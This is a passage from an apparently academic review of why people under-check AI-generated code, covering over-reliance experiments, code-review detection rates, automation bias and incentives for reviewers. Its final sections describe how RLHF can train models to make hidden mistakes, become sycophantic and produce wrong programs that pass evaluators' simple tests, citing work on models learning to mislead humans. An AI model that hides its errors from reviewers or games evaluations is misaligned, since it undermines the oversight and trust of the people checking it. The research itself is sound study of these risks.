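The most direct test used mazes instead of code. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested which one was right. In most of the experiments the AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in a pilot study. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted. Someone guessing at random would choose the same wrong exit as the AI 25% of the time.

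The researchers varied the effort of checking by using larger mazes, which take longer to solve, and by showing some people the AI's proposed path. The path was either drawn on the maze or written as a list of directions. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed a drawn path could spot the mistake without solving the maze. In the fourth experiment they varied the reward instead, and each person earned 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

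| Change | People compared | Effect on over-reliance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze instead of easy, no path shown | 85 | Up 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) |
| Drawn path added, easy maze | 170 | Down 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Drawn path added, medium maze | 170 | Down 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Drawn path added, hard maze | 170 | Down 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Drawn path instead of written, hard maze | 170 | Down 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
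| 50 cents instead of 1 cent, hard maze | 114 | Down 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

These estimates are probably in log odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes. If so, adding a drawn path to a hard maze cut the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by more than 80%, and the larger bonus cut them by about 60%.

The direction of these effects fits the attention investment model, but over-reliance measures missed errors, not how often people check. Someone may accept a wrong exit because they never checked it, or because they checked it and lost their way, which is more likely in a large maze. A drawn path makes a check quicker and more likely to succeed, so in the checking inequality reconstructed from Blackwell's model, it lowers c, the cost of a check, and raises d, the detection rate. People could therefore have caught more errors without checking more often.

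The bonus experiment avoids this problem because the money changed neither the maze nor the path, so people could catch more errors for 50 cents only by putting in more effort. The amounts also fit the model. The AI was wrong on about a quarter of the mazes in that experiment, so a check that always led to the right exit would earn an extra 12.5 cents on average with the higher bonus and a quarter of a cent with the lower one. At the study's usual pay of $4 for 20 minutes, those amounts pay for about 38 seconds and less than one second of work. Anyone who checked for the lower bonus must have had another reason, such as enjoying the mazes, as a few participants did.

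The fifth experiment measured how much people would pay for easier checking. In it, 76 people chose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing it with the path also shown, either drawn or written, for fewer credits. The offer changed after each choice until it settled near the point where the person valued the two options equally. People gave up about 19 credits more for a drawn path than for a written one. That is only about 2 cents, but it shows that they noticed the difference in effort and would pay to avoid the extra work.

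Vasconcelos and colleagues expected a drawn path to reduce over-reliance in the medium maze too, but it made no clear difference. They suggested that the maze was not hard enough. They may be right, but they chose that explanation after seeing the result.

The researchers also took care to keep trust out of the experiments by not telling people how accurate the AI was and giving no feedback on answers after the training phase. This makes the effects of effort and reward easier to see, but it leaves out the growing record of good results that should lead people to check a real coding tool less.

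### From mazes to code

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) rates the maze experiments as strong evidence for designing coding agents so that checking their work takes less effort than accepting it blindly. The experiments do strongly suggest that people respond to effort, but mistakes in code are seldom as easy to see as a line that crosses a maze wall. The same work cites a review by Fok and Weld, who concluded that explanations reduce over-reliance only to the extent that they help people verify the answer.

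An explanation can even make checking worse. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who judged AI-generated answers after seeing an explanation written by a language model relied on the AI more than those who had only the source document, and they were worse at detecting its errors. They also relied on the AI more when an answer combined several pieces of information, and the researchers suggest that they may have been avoiding the effort of validating it. Reading an explanation takes less effort than searching a document, so people may do it instead of a better check.

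Experiments on code have so far varied what people believe about the code, not how long it takes to check. Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye for Trust*, tracked the eyes of 37 students as they reviewed six proposed fixes to a charting program. The researchers labelled each fix as high or low priority and as the work of a senior or a junior developer. The students spent more visual effort on fixes labelled high priority and rated them as better, although the researchers had controlled for quality. The label didn't affect whether the students accepted a fix, and they said it hadn't influenced them.

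This fits the idea that people can adjust their effort to the stakes without consciously calculating anything. But "high priority" can mean urgent as well as important, and a reviewer has a reason to hurry when a fix is urgent. The fixes also carried the names of human authors. A passage in the paper's methods section describes a different experiment, with GitHub Copilot, which is a reason for some caution about the details.

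*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment, comes closer to the question. Its 32 participants reviewed code that was either labelled as generated by a language model or left unlabelled. They spent longer on the labelled code but didn't scrutinise it more thoroughly. If the label made errors seem more likely, Blackwell's model would predict more checking. The extra time fits that prediction better than the unchanged scrutiny does.

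Neither experiment varied the consequences to the reviewer of missing an error, so the 50-cent bonus still has no equivalent in studies of code. Even outside programming, how incentives affect people who receive AI advice is largely unexplored, according to *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025).

People seem to check more deeply when they have a reason to. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites a study of 22 professional analysts verifying AI-generated data analyses. The analysts first looked at what the tool had done, and when something seemed wrong, they looked at whether the results made sense in the data. This is close to what Blackwell calls prospecting.

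### Trust and the estimated chance of an error

An early experiment suggested that users of coding assistants might trust them too much, and so set q, the estimated chance of an error, too low. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, five security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model, and 14 worked without one.

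People with the assistant wrote secure code less often on four of the five tasks. On a database task, 36% of them left the code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of people without the assistant. In this attack, someone types text that the database then runs as a command. Yet on average, the people with the assistant believed their answers were more secure.

The difference in security is less certain than it appears from those percentages. After the researchers adjusted for people's experience and the number of tests they had run, the difference wasn't significant on any single task, and the pooled result narrowly missed significance. People with insecure answers trusted the assistant more. On a task about restricting access to files, they gave it an average trust rating of 4.0, compared with 1.5 among people with secure answers, but only about four people with the assistant had secure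 answers. Trust may have led some people to skip checks, or people who found a flaw may have trusted the assistant less as a result. The experiment didn't measure checking, and Codex was far weaker than the models of 2026, so its error rate is weak evidence about current tools.

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. They said they had thought critically on 59% of these occasions. Each additional point of confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, on a five-point scale, halved the odds that they reported thinking critically, so a 60% chance would fall to 43%. Confidence in their own ability to evaluate the output raised the odds by about a third per point.

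Both results are in the direction the model predicts. People who are confident in the AI expect fewer errors, and people who can evaluate its output easily need less attention to check it. The reasons people gave for not thinking critically also match terms in the inequality. Fifty-five mentioned trivial tasks, where an error would do little harm, and 58 mentioned difficulty inspecting the output, which makes a check take more attention and makes it less likely to catch an error. Eleven said that checking wasn't their job.

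This survey relied on self-reports and measured more than checking, since "critical thinking" included setting goals and refining requests. Fewer than a fifth of the respondents worked in computing or mathematics. The link between confidence and critical thinking could also run in either direction, because someone who examines an answer closely may find faults in it and lose confidence. In Latif and colleagues' survey, developers who read code carefully were also much less likely to accept it because it "looks right", but that result has the same limitation.

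Evidence on whether general trust affects checking is mixed. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research in which people with more trust in automation scrutinised AI output less, while those with less trust rejected correct information. Lee and colleagues found no link between general trust in generative AI and critical thinking after accounting for confidence in the task. Confidence in the task is more relevant to Blackwell's model, which uses the estimated chance of an error in a particular piece of code.

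### After the agent fails

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked less when stakes were low, time was short or the AI had been doing well. One described examining the work at first, then handing it over to the AI once it seemed to be doing a good job.

The researchers then gave 36 people who knew Python six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's solution was correct in two tasks. It failed the automatic tests in two others, with a comment that pointed to the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which the tests didn't catch. The instructions explained that the tests covered only basic functionality.

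Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Under the model, a failure should make people more careful, and one correct solution afterwards should not cancel that effect. For the newcomer in the earlier example, who can't tell whether a tool is good or bad, one failure should raise the estimated error rate from 11% to about 18%. One correct script after that should leave it at about 18%, still far above the 9% threshold in the base example. The sudden loss of care looks more like fading alertness than a revised estimate of the error rate.

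Only six people had a correct solution in between, so this pattern may not appear in a larger study. The silent defects also varied greatly in difficulty, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Overall, participants fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure as after one.

How often participants used AI agents also made no clear difference to their success at fixing silent defects. The model would predict less checking among frequent users only if their experience had been good, which the study didn't measure.

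Halfway through the session, the participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. In the second half, they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. One participant said an unexpected failure made them think there "might be a trap in the questions". Some of the improvement may have come from practice, but the model does predict improvement when people learn that errors are common. The participants' average confidence on these tasks hardly changed, falling from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5.

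These confidence ratings are among the few recent pieces of evidence of how well people judge the risk of error in generated code. Participants rated their confidence in 43 of the cases where they left a silent defect unfixed, and in 34 of those they rated it 4 or 5. However, the researchers had planted silent defects in a third of the solutions, which may be far more than the participants were used to. Someone who expected errors 5% of the time could be confident and wrong in this experiment even if 5% was about right for the tools they normally use.

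No known study of current models has compared users' estimates of the error rate with the actual rate. Such a comparison would need repeating, because a user whose estimate was right a year ago may now be too pessimistic if the models have improved faster than the tasks have grown. What people say about trust and low stakes supports the second premise, that the payoff from checking looks small. But the evidence doesn't establish that the payoff looks smaller than it is.

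### Automation bias and complacency

Research on automation offers another explanation for low levels of checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error caused by automation bias. People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem the machine didn't flag. Diomidis Spinellis (2026) applies this distinction to code review in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*. Accepting a routine that duplicates an existing one is an error of commission, and failing to notice a missing test is an error of omission.

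In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied both kinds of error in a simulated flight task. Some participants had a highly but not perfectly reliable computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. They missed events that the computer failed to report, and did worse at monitoring than people without it. Some also followed its recommendations when these contradicted their training and other instruments that were always correct.

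Complacency, a closely related idea, means monitoring a machine too little because it usually works. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on complacency and automation bias in 2010 and found both in experts as well as novices. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed for people's attention, and simple practice didn't remove it. Training and instructions didn't prevent automation bias.

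In a further experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants showed less automation bias when they were made accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of automation bias in people who use AI too, including for medical diagnosis. It adds that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

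### What the comparison of costs and benefits can explain

Much of this evidence is compatible with the attention investment model. To call people complacent, one has to show that more monitoring would have been worth the effort. Accountability makes an error worse for the person responsible, so the model predicts more checking. *Trusting the Tool* also cites a systematic review of clinical decision aids that identified the effort of verifying as one factor behind automation bias.

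Competing tasks also fit the model, because attention spent on a check can't be spent on anything else. A sales representative told Lee and colleagues that a daily quota left little time to think about the AI's output, and that missing the quota could mean losing the job. In the base example, if a deadline makes the 10 minutes needed for a check as valuable as 30 ordinary minutes, the checking threshold rises from 9% to 27%. A user who expects errors 15% of the time would check on a quiet day and skip the check before the deadline. Both choices could be right for the user, but skipping the check may be bad for whoever relies on the code.

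Some deference to the AI also fits the model. In Lee and colleagues' survey, people who doubted their own ability tended to accept the AI's output by default. If they would have missed most errors, checking would have saved them little.

The model is less able to explain the flight participants who followed wrong advice while reliable instruments contradicted it. Looking at an instrument takes a few seconds. If a three-second glance finds half of all errors, and catching one saves 220 minutes, the glance is worthwhile unless errors are rarer than about 1 in 2,200. The participants knew the machine only from an experiment, so they are unlikely to have trusted it that much. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) also reports, in its full title, that wrong advice has this effect even when people have an incentive to be accurate.

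One possible reply is that people never thought of looking at the instruments. Blackwell's simulated user may also leave an option unexplored, but only because the option seemed at the outset to need too much attention or carry too much risk. A glance at the instruments wouldn't seem to do either. If people don't consider a check at all, making it quicker or raising the reward may have no effect. The maze experiments give some support to this distinction. In one small exploratory experiment, the AI's path changed colour after crossing a wall, so people could see the error without first deciding to look for it. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

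People also skip checks that they think they ought to make. One user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed knew they were checking too little and called it "more of a discipline problem". The model could accommodate this if people give later trouble less weight than present effort. If a user in the base example counts each later minute as half a minute, the loss from a missed error falls from 240 minutes to 120, and the threshold rises to 20%. But Blackwell's model does not include this discount, which would make the user check less than is in their own interest even if their estimates were perfect.

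Another interviewee said that when they were very busy, they might not realise they were accepting output mindlessly. Habit explains such cases better than a comparison of costs and benefits does, and perhaps also explains the coding experiment, where one correct solution seemed to undo the effect of a failure. However, people may be less careful in a laboratory than at work. One participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and hadn't seemed to deserve more effort, which fits the model's explanation.

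The third premise, that people act at least roughly on the comparison, is well supported by experiments with mazes, but the support for code is weaker and mostly self-reported. Deadlines mainly change the values being compared. Habit and deference matter more when people don't make the comparison or when they ignore evidence they can already see. The model therefore probably predicts how checking differs between kinds of task better than it predicts whether a particular reviewer will respond to a particular warning.

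## Whether reviewers can see the errors

The claim that people check too little also depends on the fourth premise, that checks find errors. Suppose that the 10-minute check in the base example finds only 5% of consequential errors instead of half, and that the code has a 15% chance of containing one. The check would then save an average of 1.65 minutes, less than the 10 it takes, so the user is right to skip it. Checking would be worthwhile only if the chance of an error were above 91%. Urging this user to do more of the same reviewing would waste their time.

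Suppose another user is just as bad at spotting errors but believes they catch half. They expect each check to save 16.5 minutes, so they check everything. If they generate twenty scripts a week, they spend 200 minutes reviewing them and save about 33. They catch about one error in twenty, or one every seven weeks. When a review finds nothing, they think the chance of an error has fallen from 15% to about 8%, but it is still above 14%. This user would look conscientious in a survey of how often people check.

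### Not looking and not seeing

Some errors get through because nobody looked at the code, and others because someone looked and didn't see the problem. Suppose a group of reviewers catches 40% of errors. That could be because 40% of them read the code and catch everything while the rest approve it unread, or because all of them read it and each catches 40%. In the first case, quicker checks or higher stakes might help. In the second, the reviewers are already reading the code and need more skill, more information or a different kind of check.

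Only 25% of the developers Latif and colleagues surveyed said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. But when a reviewer misses an error, it is often hard to tell whether they read the code closely. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. Some engineers left no comment even on the code with bugs. They might have skimmed it, or read it closely and found nothing wrong. The researchers then required later participants to leave at least one comment on each piece, including the one without planted bugs. Such a rule may get people to read the code, but it doesn't help them recognize errors.

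In *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 people reviewed a code change with two planted defects. Fifty-two found a mistake in how the code handled an unusual case, 50 found a missing "break" statement, and 30 found neither. Half of those who found the first defect also found the second, compared with 44% of those who missed the first. That difference should have been much larger if most misses came from people who hardly looked.

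The order of the files affected how often reviewers found the unusual-case mistake. They found it 61% of the time when its file came first and 36% when it came last. The code was the same in both positions, so many of those who missed it at the end could probably have seen it at the beginning. A reviewer can therefore open every file and still give some too little attention. The difference was smaller for the missing "break", 52% against 43%, and was not significant.

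### How many errors reviewers find

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers, all but one of them working professionals, reviewed small programs with planted problems. When they worked without an automated review to start from, they also found about half of the problems (median 50%). Reviews in the experiment took about 40 minutes on average, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain most of the misses.

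Neither years of experience nor the severity of a problem clearly affected whether reviewers found it. The severity result is discouraging, because a check is worth more if it finds the worst errors first. However, most of the planted problems involved things like documentation and duplicated code, and only about a quarter to a third made a program work wrongly. The 50% detection rate is therefore a less certain estimate for errors with serious consequences.

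Longer code may be harder to review. The odds of finding a problem were 87% lower in one program of over 400 lines than in another of fewer than 170, though the two programs also did different things. There is stronger evidence that complex code is harder to review. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), an experiment with 385 people, reviewers accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. Whether the researchers labelled a revision as human or AI work had no clear effect.

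The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives the most detail on code written by an AI agent. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. If these were the detection rates for the 10-minute check in the base example, the checking threshold would be 27% for a beginner and 8% for an advanced programmer. At a 15% chance of an error, checking would then be worthwhile only for the advanced programmer. The experiment had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures matter less than the direction of the difference.

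Fix rates varied even more between tasks than between people. Participants fixed 8% of the silent defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest. Under the same assumptions, the threshold is 57% for the hardest task and 6% for the easiest. Ten minutes of reading may therefore be well worth the time for one kind of error and nearly useless for another.

These rates depend on more than whether people can see the errors, because they also count people who barely looked and people who noticed a defect but failed to repair it. The researchers describe some participants who ran generic checks, others who never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and others who misread evidence that did expose it. The first two groups were active but looked in the wrong place, so only the last group had the error in front of them.

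More effort seems to help. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair, and the study didn't assign people to work longer, so the difference overstates what five more minutes of checking would achieve. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed another rated themselves almost a point more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task where they succeeded. They may have put more effort into that task, or finding the defect may have made them feel more thorough.

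### The cost of false alarms

The checking inequality has so far assumed that a check never raises a false alarm. To drop this assumption, let f be the probability that a check flags code with no consequential error, and let a be the cost of investigating the alarm. The check is then worthwhile when:

q · d · (L − r) − (1 − q) · f · a > c

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) measured both kinds of mistake on a related task, in which programmers judged AI-written postconditions (statements of what must be true when a piece of code finishes). They rejected 49.0% of the wrong postconditions and 26.1% of the correct ones. If they had been guessing at random, they would have rejected equal shares of both, so they had some ability to tell them apart, but not much. For one function, 92% of participants accepted the correct postcondition and only 10%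 rejected the incorrect one. Participants were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

The researchers suggest two explanations. People may be inclined to accept what an AI has written, or it may be harder to show that a logical statement is false than to confirm that it is true. Warning people about automation bias might help with the first problem but would not help with the second.

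The table below applies these rates to the base example, assuming each false alarm takes 20 minutes to investigate. The figures are only illustrative, because judging a short logical statement is different from reviewing a script.

| Chance of an error before the check | Share of alarms that are correct | Chance of an error after a pass | Expected net saving (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 41% | 41.3 |
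| 15% | 25% | 11% | 1.7 |
| 5% | 9% | 3.5% | −9.6 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.7% | −14.1 |

When the chance of an error is 15%, the check is barely worthwhile, and three in four alarms are false. Below about 4.6%, the check would not be worthwhile even if it took no time, because investigating false alarms takes more time than catching real errors saves. False alarms can also lead the user to break working code while trying to fix it.

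### Why generated code might be harder to review

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis argues that AI removes a safeguard. Programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand have to understand it to get far. But someone reviewing an AI-generated change that has already passed its automatic tests can approve it while wrongly believing they understand it. In terms of the inequality, they overestimate d, and nothing happens to correct them.

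He supports this with two findings from psychology. Justin Kruger and David Dunning described what is now called the Dunning–Kruger effect in 1999. People who scored in the bottom quarter on tests of humour, grammar and logic were on average at the 12th percentile, but placed themselves at the 62nd. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. People rated how well they understood devices such as sewing machines, tried to explain them step by step, and then gave themselves lower ratings.

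Neither finding came from studies of code. Spinellis infers that junior programmers are at more risk of accepting faulty AI-generated code, and beginners did miss the most defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. But missing more errors doesn't show that they overrated their ability to find them, and in Tufano and colleagues' experiment, reviewers did about equally well whatever their experience. The point about the missing safeguard is stronger, because it applies to experts too.

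#### Plausible mistakes

Spinellis also argues that AI mistakes are harder to see. Human programmers make mistakes for many reasons, including slips, overload and misapplied rules, and a reviewer who thinks differently may notice them. A language model produces likely sequences of text, so its code tends to look right even when it is wrong. Training a model to produce code that reviewers approve could make its mistakes even harder to see.

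This argument is reasonable, but a human author's mistake usually looked right to the author too. Reviewers found about half of the planted problems in the earlier experiments and 39% of the silent defects in the agent's code, but these rates don't settle the matter because the errors, the people and the tasks all differed. Experiments that put a human or an AI label on the same code don't settle it either, because they measure the effect of the label. A fair test would give the same reviewers human-written and AI-written code, each with errors that arose naturally.

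Some field evidence points the other way. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that developers at one company were 5.3 percentage points more likely to fix a bug in the week after making an AI-labelled code change than after making other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to add a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. The remaining difference of 0.3 points could easily be chance. The paper calls this result suggestive because it couldn't link a fix to the change that had caused the bug. It would also have missed any error that took more than two weeks to surface or that somebody else fixed.

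#### Missing parts

When code leaves out a necessary check, there is no faulty line for a reviewer to notice. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes an AI-written routine for updating a user's profile. The routine took the user's identity from the request without confirming it, so anyone could alter the request and change another person's profile. One developer immediately saw that the check was missing. In 14 coding sessions, only one other developer caught a security problem that the task hadn't mentioned, by asking the AI whether there were any. The remaining 12 either didn't review for security or were satisfied with code that had unaddressed flaws.

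Reviewers of human-written code have the same difficulty. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) studied reviews of Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. Reviewers were more likely to catch defects they could recognise from a few lines, such as a wrongly calculated buffer size, than problems that show up only when the code runs or problems with access control and authentication, which require understanding more of the system.

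*Which bugs are missed in code reviews* (2022) classified 187 bugs that reviewers had missed in open-source projects. About 51% were semantic, which broadly means that the code didn't do what was intended, and only 1.6% were memory bugs. These percentages partly reflect how common each kind of bug is, but they still suggest that a reviewer needs to know what the code is for.

#### Nobody to ask

A reviewer can ask a colleague why their code looks odd, but there may be nobody who can explain generated code. In the survey of 239 practitioners in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 29.3% gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause a review of an AI-written change, compared with 14.6% for a human-written one. Respondents were also more likely to count their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence for approval when the change was AI-written (55.2%, against 28.5% for human-written changes).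 This reasoning takes more attention than asking a colleague, and the reviewer may not know which cases are critical.

The user's prompt can supply some of the missing explanation. In the eye-tracking experiment *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, code labelled as AI-generated came with the prompt that had supposedly produced it, and 14 of the 32 participants used the prompt. Some checked the code against it, and others treated it as background. The researchers had planted faults in the code but didn't count how many the participants found, so the experiment doesn't show whether reading the prompt helped people find them.

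#### Unfamiliar errors

Reviewers may also be looking for the wrong errors. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 code samples by human developers and three language models. The AI-generated code contained more unused constructs, more leftover debugging code and more high-risk security vulnerabilities. The human code was more complex and had more maintainability problems. A reviewer used to colleagues' mistakes might therefore spend too little time on security.

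But the same comparison found the AI code simpler and more repetitive, which should make it easier to read. Many AI errors are also of familiar kinds. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that the studies it reviewed most often found functional bugs, where the program does the wrong thing, and stability bugs. Both papers cover models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may make different mistakes. If the typical errors keep changing, reviewers will have trouble learning where to look, as Blackwell and Green's Sue did with her arrows.

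### When errors become rare

As models improve, reviewers have fewer errors to find, which might make them worse at finding those that remain. Research on visual search has shown that people miss a target more often when it rarely appears, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005. When they cut the frequency of targets from 50% to 1%, the share that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

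Trained people are also more likely to miss targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of this effect in radiologists and airport screeners, and reports that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks contain a target.

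On the accounts given in two papers, a person can keep their eyes on a display and still miss a rare target. For searches of changing displays, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes the misses to how strong a signal people need. It rejects the more obvious explanation, that people give up too soon when they expect to find nothing. Giving up too soon would be a failure to look, and would fit the attention investment model well. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* they attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention.

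In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards made people faster and more accurate at finding rare targets, but when reward and frequency conflicted, frequency had the stronger effect. People therefore respond to the payoff, as Blackwell's model predicts, but the payoff doesn't fully offset the effect of rarity.

No known experiment has shown the low-prevalence effect in code review. It may not carry over unchanged, because a baggage screener glances at an image for something like a knife, whereas a code reviewer reasons for minutes about an error that could take almost any form. But attention can drift while reading code too, and the improvement that Dissanayake and colleagues saw once participants knew their first results is also consistent with the effect. If the effect does apply to code, people review less well at work than in laboratory experiments with as many planted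 defects as theirs.

Even so, fewer errors would probably get past reviewers if models improved. At Wolfe's miss rates, people searching 1,000 images would miss 35 of 500 targets if half the images contained one, and 3 of 10 if 1% did. People find a smaller share of the targets when targets are rare, but they also miss fewer in total.

Something similar could happen with code. Suppose that better models cut the error rate from 15% to 5%, and that this lowers the detection rate from 50% to 35%. Out of 1,000 reviewed scripts, the number with an undetected error falls from 75 to about 33. Anyone who still assumes that review catches half of the errors would expect 25. The expected saving from each 10-minute check falls from 16.5 minutes to under 4, so skipping the check becomes the better choice for the user.

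Telling reviewers to slow down may not help much. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe's group tried, including forcing slower responses and having two people search together. Only one improved the detection of rare targets, which was inserting bursts in which targets were common and telling people how they had done. This also produced more false alarms, and for code that is usually correct, reviewers could spend more time investigating those than they would have lost to the extra errors they caught.

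## What an approval is worth when reviewers are paid or obliged to check

The checking inequality assumes that the person who checks the code is the one who avoids trouble later. This often isn't true of people whose job is to review. Someone who rates a model's answers for its developer may never use the model, and an engineer who approves a colleague's change may never work on that part of the program again. If missed errors don't affect the reviewer, the inequality implies that checking isn't worth the reviewer's attention.

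Such reviewers check anyway because they earn a wage, care about their reputation or may be liable for what they let through. Blackwell treats a fee for finished work as an external reward, outside the attention investment model. Applying the inequality to paid review therefore stretches the model by requiring an exchange rate between attention and everything else a reviewer cares about. Staton needed a similar rate when he counted a careless secretary's embarrassment as effort. A researcher could choose the rate afterwards to fit whatever a reviewer did, so the stretched model is better at predicting the direction of a change than its size.

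### How large a penalty would have to be

Suppose a reviewer earns a fixed wage and bears none of the loss from a missed error, but the employer audits some of the approved changes. Let t be the probability that the employer finds a missed error and traces it to the reviewer. Let F be the penalty, measured in minutes of attention that the reviewer would spend to avoid it. A check is then worthwhile for the reviewer when:

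q · d · t · F > c

In the base example, a check takes 10 minutes and finds half of all errors. If 5% of changes contain an error and the employer catches one missed error in ten, the condition is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.1 × F > 10, so F must exceed 4,000 minutes, or about 67 hours of attention, for a single missed error. Someone who bore the loss themselves would make the same check if catching an error saved them more than 400 minutes. The reviewer needs an incentive ten times as large because nine in ten missed errors have no consequences for them.

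The employer can reduce the necessary penalty by auditing more. If it catches half of the missed errors, F only has to exceed 800 minutes. But at the original audit rate, the penalty for a reviewer who can find only 5% of errors would have to exceed 40,000 minutes, or about four months of full-time work, and it would mostly punish people for errors they couldn't see.

Even a moderate penalty falls on careful reviewers too. With F at 4,000, a reviewer who approves every change unread can expect a penalty worth 20 minutes per change. A reviewer who checks spends 10 minutes on each change and can still expect a penalty worth another 10. One missed error is weak evidence of neglect, because a careful reviewer still lets through half as many errors as one who never looks. If the employer audits only approvals, the safest choice for the reviewer is to send every change back.

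### Raters whose judgements train models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, AI developers use people's ratings to train language models. Raters compare answers or mark them as good or bad. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements, and then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn high scores. If raters accept wrong answers that look right, the reward model learns to score such answers highly, and training makes them more common.

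Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the mathematics. In an idealised version of this training, the new probability of each answer is proportional to:

old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose a model answers a programming question correctly 50% of the time, makes an obvious mistake 25% of the time and a hidden mistake 25% of the time. Raters catch every obvious mistake and no hidden ones, so correct answers and hidden mistakes both earn a reward of 1, and obvious mistakes earn 0. With β at 2, training raises correct answers to 64% and hidden mistakes to 32%, and cuts obvious mistakes to 4%.

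The model in this example has improved, but its remaining errors are harder to find. Reviewers with the same blind spots as the raters would have caught half of its errors before training but only 12% afterwards.

Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They prove that light training increases sycophancy when answers that agree with the false belief receive higher rewards, on average, than answers that correct it. In their experiments, such reward gaps were common, and the model's behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried. The proof covers any yes-or-no property of an answer, so it would also apply to hidden mistakes.

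#### An influential experiment and its critics

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how RLHF affects human evaluators. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs, then paid people to judge the models' output from before and after training. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each answer about a passage, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct judgements, for example $3 instead of $1.50 on the reading task.

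| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval rate (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved more of the models' outputs after the models were trained, although the models had barely become more accurate. Payment kept the evaluators working at least as hard as before, but they caught a smaller share of the errors. On the reading task they used the full three minutes both times, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

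The programming result also suggests how this can happen. In a pilot study, people typically judged a program by writing two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, its wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. They were also harder to read, so evaluators depended more on those tests.

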